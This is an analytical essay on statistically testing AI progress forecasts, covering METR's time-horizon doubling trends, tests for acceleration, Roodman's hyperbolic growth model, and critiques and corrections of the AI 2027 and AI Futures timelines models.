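METR's original paper offers a longer test because it came out in March 2025, before the outcomes. It mainly estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019, but also identified a possible acceleration in 2024 to about four months. Over the nine months after the paper, these rates imply growth of about 2.4 times and 4.8 times. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the actual growth over those nine months at about six times. The faster rate was much closer, and METR had raised it before seeing the later systems, so trying different start dates after the fact can't explain its success.

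The next test uses a new set of tasks. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days).

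Astra's release began on 3 September, 283 days after Opus 4.5's. Extending the January trends over that period gives forecasts of 14, 24 and 49 hours. A 40-hour work week is closest to the 49 hours forecast from the 2024 trend. This is only a rough check, because the tasks are new and the work-week figure is rounded and second-hand. The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days estimated in January, so it doesn't support extrapolating the fastest trend unchanged.

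The longer gap matters because differences between growth rates accumulate while the measurement error in the starting point does not. For the forecasts from the 2019 and 2024 trends to be as far apart as the two ends of Opus 4.5's interval takes

$$\frac{\log_2(729/170)}{1/88.6-1/196.5}\approx339\ \text{days}$$

Separating the 2023 and 2024 trends by the same amount takes 577 days, or about 19 months. A researcher needs fewer days if the systems being compared share the same errors, but 73 days was unlikely to be enough.

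Adding later points also changed one of the fits very little. Poleg uses 26 systems up to April 2026 from METR's results file and reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. The January estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days. The agreement suggests that the trend since 2023 roughly continued for a few months, although the March correction also affected the later fit.

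Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's series greatly overestimate what AI systems can do on real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

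Drawing a curve of METR's form through those figures gives a 50% horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. This crude calculation, based on two groups of tasks, implies a doubling time of about five months. These horizons are far shorter than METR's but grow only somewhat more slowly. Naam's evidence is therefore a strong objection to reading METR's horizons as the length of job an AI system can do in practice, but a weaker objection to using METR's past horizons to forecast its future ones.

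### Testing on new tasks

Several studies of METR's data hold out some tasks and test whether a curve fitted to the rest predicts how a system will do on them. Such a test can't show whether the trend predicts the next system.

In its March post, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the success curve to the rest and predicted the results for the missing family. Its usual method estimates a separate slope $\beta$ for every AI system. A simpler version with one slope for all systems predicted better, apparently because the noise from estimating each slope outweighed the benefit. The separate slopes fit the data used for fitting more closely, so testing on held-out tasks revealed a small case of overfitting.

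Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used that simpler version as their baseline in a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their two alternatives had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement came from allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

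The flat region complicates any test for acceleration, because a system improving at a steady rate would pass through it quickly and appear to speed up, then appear to slow down again. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the systems' underlying abilities without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the baseline horizons, so the familiar plot may reflect ability more than task length. Nguyen and Fithian didn't use release dates in any of the fits and don't dispute the exponential growth.

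Errors in the human times affect the growth rate much less than they affect the horizons. If all the human times are too long by the same percentage, every horizon is too long by that percentage, but the slope of the trend line on a log scale stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

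Errors that affect old and new systems differently can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks. METR's own change of tasks lowered the early horizons and raised the late ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, a larger effect than any of these variations had.

### Whether growth sped up

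On the old tasks, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 included the long-run estimate of 196 days. On the new tasks, the upper end of the interval is 161 days, so growth since 2023 looks faster than before. These intervals include the uncertainty from METR's particular sample of tasks, but not from the choice of 2023 as the starting date.

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capability of frontier systems and estimated the date of the break from the data. They found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the factor of two that they had set for declaring an acceleration.

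Ho and colleagues also checked how often the method finds an acceleration that isn't there. In artificial data with constant growth, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, a detection would make the odds of a real acceleration only about 2.6 times higher, even if the method never missed one. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

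Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which a straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They attribute this to the rapid spread after that date of reasoning models, which are AI systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They chose September 2024 because it was the hardest moment for the method, so the test is a useful case study but weak evidence about the average accuracy of such forecasts. The estimated break came several months before reasoning models did, so either its date is imprecise or something else contributed.

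The two measures agree fairly well, since METR's estimates also suggested a change in 2024, but this is not independent confirmation because the same AI systems appear in both series. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores correlated closely with the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. A single mathematics benchmark gave 0.97, but they warn that this figure may be high only because about ten systems had both measurements.

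Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a second, more recent possible acceleration, based on a METR investigation of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

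The estimate changed when METR added systems that Anthropic had not released. It was about 1.7 before then, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From the public systems alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept growing at the old rate. A single jump and a lasting increase in growth can look alike for a few months, but they lead to very different forecasts. More historical data can't settle which one occurred, but results from the next few systems might.

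### Exponential growth and its rivals

METR compared three curves for the trend up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in the horizon itself or a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. These curves are quite different, and an in-sample comparison can rule out a very bad one even with a short record. It is much less able to distinguish an exponential from a slightly bent one, as the 12-point example shows.

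METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which begins like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. It also warns that small changes in the data could give wildly different ceilings. To see why, write $E$ for the exponential trend and $K$ for the ceiling. The logistic curve is

$$\frac{E}{1+E/K}$$

When an exponential trend reaches 12 hours, the corresponding logistic with a ceiling of 120 hours gives 10.9 hours. This 9% difference is impossible to detect when horizons are uncertain by a factor of two, so a good exponential fit is almost no evidence against a ceiling ten times the current level. After five more doublings, the exponential gives 384 hours and the logistic gives 91.

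An out-of-sample test wouldn't have distinguished the two curves so far, because they also made nearly the same forecasts. Later results won't distinguish them either once the best systems complete nearly all the tasks, because METR can then no longer tell whether the systems' horizons are still doubling. It needs longer tasks to test either curve further.

### Old data and recent data

The small number of frontier systems is a strong reason to use the full record to test whether the trend bends. If 12 points are split at two thirds, the first estimation has an eighth of the full record's information about a bend, and only four forecasts are left to score. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, cite a result by Ashley that it typically takes more than 100 out-of-sample observations to show that one forecasting model is significantly better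 than another, whereas METR had 11 frontier systems in total.

Brooks and colleagues propose a compromise for small samples. They start forecasting as soon as there are enough points to estimate the models, and weight each squared error in inverse proportion to its expected variance. A curve fitted to three points gives a forecast whose error variance is 20 times that of the noise, so its error gets little weight. With eight points, the ratio is 2.9. The method doesn't require choosing a split date, and in their simulations it picked the right model in small samples considerably more often than the usual approach.

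Their weighted score is closely related to in-sample fit. For a correctly specified model, let $f_t$ be the variance of the forecast error at date $t$ divided by the noise variance. If scoring starts as soon as the model can be estimated, the score is

$$\frac{\text{full-sample sum of squared errors}}{\sum 1/f_t}$$

With 12 points, and with both the line and the curve started at the fourth point, the method selects the curve only if the t-statistic for the bend is above roughly 3, which is stricter than the ordinary 5% threshold of 2.26. It would therefore often select the line when growth was really speeding up, but it would also be less likely to select the curve because of a bend produced by noise.

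The case for giving recent data more weight is better when forecasting the next system. The trend since 2019 underpredicted progress in the nine months after METR's first paper, for Opus 4.6 on the full set of tasks, and apparently for the systems of late 2026. Low power can't explain these misses, since they were all in the same direction and grew with the length of the forecast. But they overlap in time, so they aren't three independent failures.

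Using only recent data also makes estimates less precise. With 12 equally spaced points, a growth rate estimated from the last six has a standard error 2.9 times that of one estimated from all 12. METR's shortest window also gave the most extreme estimate, as one would expect from either a real acceleration or noise. The figure of 3.6 months reported in November lies between the January estimates since 2023 and since 2024. Because those two estimates are so imprecise, a forecaster has more reason to average them than to pick the one that happened to do better in the last comparison.

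The analyst's freedom to choose dates is a problem for both full-sample fits and backtests. Starting the trend in 2019, 2023 or 2024 can give a doubling time of anywhere from three to six and a half months, and an analyst can pick the forecast origin that makes a favoured trend look best. Fixing these dates before the next release removes this freedom and still lets the analyst use all the existing data.

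Few people have done this systematically. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the field lacks both resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration and independent validation of influential models. A forecast of METR's series that others could score later would have to specify the version of the task set, the rule for deciding which AI systems count and the date of the outcome, and give a range wide enough to include the measurement error.

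## Comparing models of AI takeoff

A forecaster who extends METR's trend assumes that the causes of past progress will keep operating at about the same strength. Takeoff models do without this assumption, because in them AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems. The main question is how fast capability grows once this loop becomes strong. The loop was weak until recently, so past data contain very little information about it.

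In the econometric dispute, Inoue, Kilian and Diebold, like Hansen and Timmermann, mostly discuss models that forecast the same outcome and have coefficients estimated from data. Takeoff models often forecast different outcomes from one another and have coefficients that were not estimated from data.

### Guessed parameters and mismatched outcomes

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 parameters, by Thomas Kwa's count in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). As of January 2026, METR had measured only 14 AI systems on its expanded task set, too few to estimate 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project took some of the parameter values from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

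Information criteria can't determine the right penalty for a model with 33 guessed parameters. AIC penalizes each estimated coefficient because estimating it fits some of the noise. Values chosen without looking at the data can't have fit any noise, so they should carry no penalty. But forecasters usually know the data well and tend to drop guesses that match it badly. This is a specification search with no list of rejected models, so nobody can work out where the right penalty falls between zero and the full penalty for 33 coefficients.

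The models also forecast different things. A Diebold-Mariano test needs two forecasts of the same outcome, but one model predicts when AI will take over coding, another predicts what share of AI research AI can automate, and a third predicts world output. Forecast dates can differ widely even for outcomes that sound alike. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

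### Curves that agree until the record ends

Suppose a capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months for three years. The exponential $E(t)=4^t$, with $t$ in years, describes this exactly. A hyperbola comes very close:

$$H(t)=1.11\left(1-\frac{t}{9}\right)^{-10.26}$$

Each doubling of the hyperbola takes about 6.5% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into nine years.

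| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.6 |
| 3 (record ends) | 64 | 71 |
| 4 | 256 | 460 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,500 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 87,000 |
| 9 | 262,144 | infinite |

During the three years on record, the curves never differ by more than about 11%. With 12 evenly spaced measurements that typically miss the trend by about a third, a full-sample test would detect the hyperbola's bend only about 12% of the time. Holding out part of the record for testing doesn't help, because the held-out dates also fall within those three years, when the curves are nearly the same. One year after the record ends, the curves differ by a factor of 1.8, which a single bad measurement could obscure. After two years, they differ by a factor of 4.4.

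The same thing happens with real data. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's time horizons. The difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. To choose between such curves, a forecaster needs more data or an argument about what drives progress.

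### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied a much longer record, which he built from estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. His model is a hyperbola with random shocks. In informal terms, the growth rate of output $y$ is

$$\frac{\dot y}{y}=s\,y^{B}+\delta+\varepsilon$$

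Here $s$ and $\delta$ are constants, $\varepsilon$ is a random shock, and $B$ measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, if we ignore $\delta$ and the shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes 32% less time.

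The model gives a probability distribution for output at each recorded date, given output at the previous one. Roodman chose the parameters that make the whole sequence of observations most probable under these distributions. This method works even though the early observations are centuries or millennia apart and the latest ones about a decade. Because the oldest figures are so uncertain, he gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

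In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median path becomes infinite in 2047. The estimated probability that output never becomes infinite is about $10^{-69}$. A full-sample test on a longer version of the data, which starts in 1 million BCE, overwhelmingly rejects constant exponential growth.

Roodman then checked where each observation fell in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the model is right, about a tenth of the observations should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on, in no particular order. With annual data after 1950, the model failed on both the spread and the order. With one observation per decade, it passed the test of spread, but Roodman warns that the smaller sample may have reduced the test's power. Even in the decade data, each observation from 1960 on fell lower in its distribution than the one before. Seven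 independent values would come out in descending order only once in 5,040 tries on average, so the pattern is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the many other patterns Roodman could have noticed.

That check uses parameters estimated on all the data through 2019. Roodman also ran an expanding-window version. For each observation, he estimated the model on earlier observations only, simulated 10,000 paths that allowed for uncertainty in the parameters, and recorded the percentile at which the actual value fell. The estimation often failed for the earliest dates and became stable around 1500. This version showed the same pattern more strongly, with output high relative to the forecasts in the first century of the industrial revolution and low since 1960.

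The median predicted date of infinite output also moved, from 2031 with data through 2000 to 2047 with data through 2019. When Roodman used another economist's estimates of early output, the predicted date with data through 2000 was 2022.

The full-sample test gives strong evidence that growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy over thousands of years. A forecaster needs to know whether it still does, and the observations since 1960 suggest that it doesn't, or at least less strongly. Roodman's full-sample diagnostics already showed the recent slowdown, so it could be found without splitting the data, by looking at the errors in chronological order rather than at one overall measure of fit.

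One hyperbola of this kind has been tested out of sample. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. Roodman's model, fitted to population through 2019, gives a median date of 2175 for infinite population.

Roodman thinks the infinities indicate that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, so he doesn't take them literally. He also thinks they indicate that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory implies. In one simulation he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output accelerated towards an explosion and then collapsed to zero. A long record of accelerating growth can therefore precede either an explosion or a collapse.

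### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying quantitative model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each supplied ranges for the parameters, and a program repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a distribution of dates.

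The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend, starting with a 15-minute horizon at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slowing growth. The extension stops at the horizon that the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs, which was 1.5 months for Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland. The model then shortens the time to reach that horizon to allow for AI's contribution to research.

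On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65, and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to $4.5/0.1=45$ months, and with $t$ in months the horizon is

$$H(t)=15\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}$$

This is Roodman's equation with $B=0.15$ and without $\delta$ or the shocks. The choice of curve largely determines how much the other guesses matter. For example, Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. The exponential takes 28 months to rise from the lower threshold to the higher, while the superexponential takes less than eight.

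titotal objected that the original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, although it is among the most influential numbers in the model. At 8% the horizon would become infinite after 56 months, and at 15% after 30. titotal also pointed out that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there just as soon.

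The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling should depend on capability rather than the date. This removes the absurdity, since extending the same curve backwards from 15 minutes gives a system at 15 nanoseconds a doubling time of about 16 years and puts it about 160 years behind one at 15 minutes.

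The two sides also disagree about the reasons to expect growth to speed up. The reply argues that an AI system better than humans at every task could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. It also argues that long tasks rely heavily on shared skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so later doublings should require less progress. titotal thinks later doublings could be harder for AI systems, because far more tutorials and examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. The reply acknowledges that even if horizons eventually become infinite, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect a speed-up, but not to expect it now or to set it at 10%.

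### Running the model backwards

titotal tested the model by running it into the past, which forecasters call a backcast. It implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI assistance. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The superexponential curve also matched METR's earlier measurements badly.

The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a coding error. The model assumed that AI made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and, with Lifland's values, 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. The code took the halfway value to be the geometric mean of those numbers:

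$$\sqrt{1.1\times8.5}=3.06$$

Lifland had meant to apply this to the increase over 1, which gives a much smaller speed-up at the midpoint:

$$1+\sqrt{0.1\times7.5}=1.87$$

For past dates, the faulty version gives values below 1, which would mean AI assistance had once slowed research down. Correcting it moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections and improvements together moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

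After the correction, the superexponential curve matched the past much better, while the exponential did worse on the earliest systems. METR's 80% horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-3 to 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 57 months. By a rough calculation that ignores AI assistance, the same rise would take 69 months on the superexponential curve and 40 months on an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months. According to the reply, the good match was "in significant part due to luck", since nobody had checked it before publication.

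A backcast falls between an in-sample and an out-of-sample test. The forecasters didn't estimate the parameters from the past data, but they had seen those data when they chose the parameters, so the test isn't independent. In this case the backcast was most useful for finding a mistake, which even a test with very little statistical power can do.

The AI Futures Project and titotal also disagree about how closely a model should match the past. The AI Futures Project gives less weight to systems before GPT-3.5, because METR measured them on a different kind of task. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the disagreement is about this question and that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. There are good reasons to doubt the early measurements, but dropping them removes much of the evidence about whether the trend bends, since the first and last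 points provide half of it. A forecaster who drops them has to rely more on the conceptual arguments.

The model's second method, which its creators preferred, is harder to check. It begins with the date when AI systems match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The published description fits a curve to past scores, but titotal found that the simulations instead used dates supplied by the forecasters. According to the reply, those dates were judgmental adjustments of the fitted curve. The method then adds time for time horizons to lengthen and for several further steps, such as going from small coding projects to large ones. By titotal's count, the median values give about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the further steps. More than half of that wait is therefore for steps that no AI system had yet taken, so there were no past durations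 to compare with the guesses.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with a three-stage one that continues to superintelligence. In the first stage, AI takes over all of an AI company's coding. In the second, AI systems become as good as the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

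The first stage is based on the most data. It starts from METR's trend and adjusts it for slower growth in computing power and labour, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that doublings get easier. But the forecaster still has to guess what horizon would be enough to automate coding. The later stages depend mainly on how quickly research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies down and further progress needs more computing power. Past data can't be used to distinguish between these outcomes, because the simulations differ mainly in what happens after AI takes over research.

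Some first-stage judgments also have very large effects. According to METR's note, changing only the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Lifland kept the old form of the curve for the new model, with each doubling taking about 8% less effort than the last in the median case. He had also estimated how difficult doublings would be at different horizons, without knowing what his answers would imply for the curve. Those estimates implied that the curve rises too steeply at short horizons compared with long ones, but he found no better curve that was as simple.

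According to the reply to titotal, Lifland ruled out a 30% reduction per doubling partly because it backcast poorly. This is a reasonable use of the historical data, but it means a good backcast of METR's series is no longer an independent test of the new model.

The earlier model put the median date for a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. The AI Futures Project attributes the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. If changing a model's structure can move its median by about four years, the spread of dates from any one version understates the uncertainty.

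Lifland also adjusts the model's output by judgment. With his parameters, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within three years, but his own estimate is 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. Diebold distinguishes comparing forecasts from comparing models, and by that distinction a later success for the 60% figure would support Lifland's forecast but not necessarily the model.

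Kwa built a simpler alternative with eight parameters, which reduces the number of guesses. Its median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research is in 2032. He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because the model's main effect is AI automating research, and AI had automated very little research before 2025.

Older models have had at least some of their inputs tested. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, and it originally predicted such AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated inputs the model's median dates are in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those improvements tested his forecasts of the inputs, but not the way the model turns them into a date.

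There is little evidence so far for the AI Futures Project's view that brain-based forecasting has "a surprisingly good track record". Hans Moravec's first forecast, made in 1988, was for 2010, and the forecasts Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made in about 2000 were for the late 2020s.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* also made predictions for 2025, which were genuine forecasts, unlike the backcast. Its creators compared them with events and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to "more like 75%".

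In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive around March 2028, and at 75% around November 2027. This assumes that the shortfall stays the same, which becomes doubtful once AI does much of the research.

The grade for 2025 is very weak evidence about that later period. In the corrected timelines model, AI's contribution to algorithmic progress rises from 10% at the start to about 19% after nine months. Half of overall progress comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up. By the end of 2025, this rise adds less than a week of progress compared with a version in which AI's contribution stays at 10%. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, the same equation makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast as it would be without AI. A forecaster could be completely wrong about that acceleration and still get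 almost the same grade for 2025.

More formally, let $\theta_1$ stand for the parameters that affect early progress and $\theta_2$ for those that affect only the later stages. If the forecaster's beliefs about the two are independent, observing early progress $y$ leaves the beliefs about the later stages unchanged:

$$p(\theta_2\,|\,y)=p(\theta_2)$$

The two sets of parameters may not be independent in practice, since the same people chose both. A good grade is some evidence of the forecasters' judgment, and a poor one is a reason to trust their other guesses less. But this evidence about the forecasters is weak when the later questions are so different from the early ones. The creators also graded their own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions compare influential models with outcomes, because the stakes justify the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic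 models receive.

### Scoring a range of predictions

Forecasters can test a model with guessed parameter ranges without estimating the parameters from data. Each random draw from the ranges produces one possible future, and thousands of draws produce a probability distribution for something observable, such as METR's time horizon a year from now. The prior predictive density, also called the marginal likelihood, is the height of that distribution at the value that occurs. The ratio of two models' densities is their Bayes factor.

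This score needs no separate penalty for complexity, because parameters that add uncertainty to the predictions make the distribution wider and lower. For example, one model might forecast a median horizon of 10 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling, and another a median of 16 hours with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. If the horizon turns out to be 20 hours, the second median is much closer, but the Bayes factor favours the second model by only 1.07 to 1 because its predictions were more spread out.

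Diebold's case for using all the data applies to this method only if the forecasters chose their ranges before seeing the data. If they chose a range because it matched METR's measurements through 2025, scoring the model on those measurements counts the same evidence twice, the problem that worried Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee. Scoring should therefore begin with the first outcome after the forecasters fixed their ranges. The models must also predict the same outcome, so forecasters may need to add a METR-style horizon to a model that lacks one.

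### Testing one component

Researchers can also measure parts of a takeoff model before takeoff. In Kwa's model, if AI can do a share $f$ of research tasks, research goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. He put $f$ at 25% to 50% for January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. METR's note suggests estimating the speed-up with randomized trials in which some people work with AI and others without, and repeating the trials over time to see how quickly automation increases.

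Suppose one trial finds a speed-up of 1.5 and another, a year later, finds 2. The automated share has gone from a third to a half. Kwa assumes that this share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, where effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. With his starting assumptions it grows about 13-fold a year. The two trials then imply

$$\frac1v=\frac{\ln 13}{\ln\left(\frac{2-1}{1.5-1}\right)}\approx3.7$$

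A higher $1/v$ means that automation responds more slowly to better AI. Kwa's range is 1.5 to 4.2. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, automation would reach 99% about 6.6 years after the second trial if $1/v$ were 3.7, and 2.7 years after if it were 1.5. But if the second trial's speed-up could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4, $1/v$ could be between 2.5 and 7.6 even if the first trial was perfectly accurate, so the trials would have to be large to narrow the forecast much.

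Inoue and Kilian's argument about power applies here. The data are expensive and the effect is hard to measure, so a researcher estimating it should use every observation instead of holding some back. The opposing concern about structural change applies to forecasts of further automation, because the first half of research tasks may be much easier to automate than the last tenth, and no trial at today's level of automation can rule that out. A model could also have the right value for every component and still combine them wrongly.

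### Intermediate predictions

Forecasters can test the models before takeoff occurs by recording their conflicting predictions about the next few years and checking them against what happens. Inoue and Kilian's objection to splitting the sample doesn't apply to new data. Hansen and Timmermann's concern about searching still applies, but recording the scoring rule in advance addresses much of it.

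The most useful predictions to test are those on which the models already disagree. Two models that both extend METR's trend for a year will get nearly the same score, whatever they predict about superintelligence. The speed-up from AI assistance is a better test. In the AI 2027 timelines model, the faulty version put this speed-up at 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder, and the corrected version put it at 1.87. A good trial could distinguish those values while humans were still doing most of the research. Sarma and colleagues propose similar signposts, such as AI automating more than half of AI research or completing software projects that take several weeks.

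A recorded prediction also has to come from the model it will be used to judge. The AI 2027 website showed a curve of rising time horizons, and two of the project's members cited new METR results as consistent with it. But titotal found that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and the AI Futures Project later found that a coding error had made the curve differ from its caption too. The reply argues that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have supported short timelines more strongly if the project had used that path. If forecasters published the code, the parameter ranges and the full distribution of predictions together before the results came in, nobody would have to reconstruct afterwards what the model had predicted.
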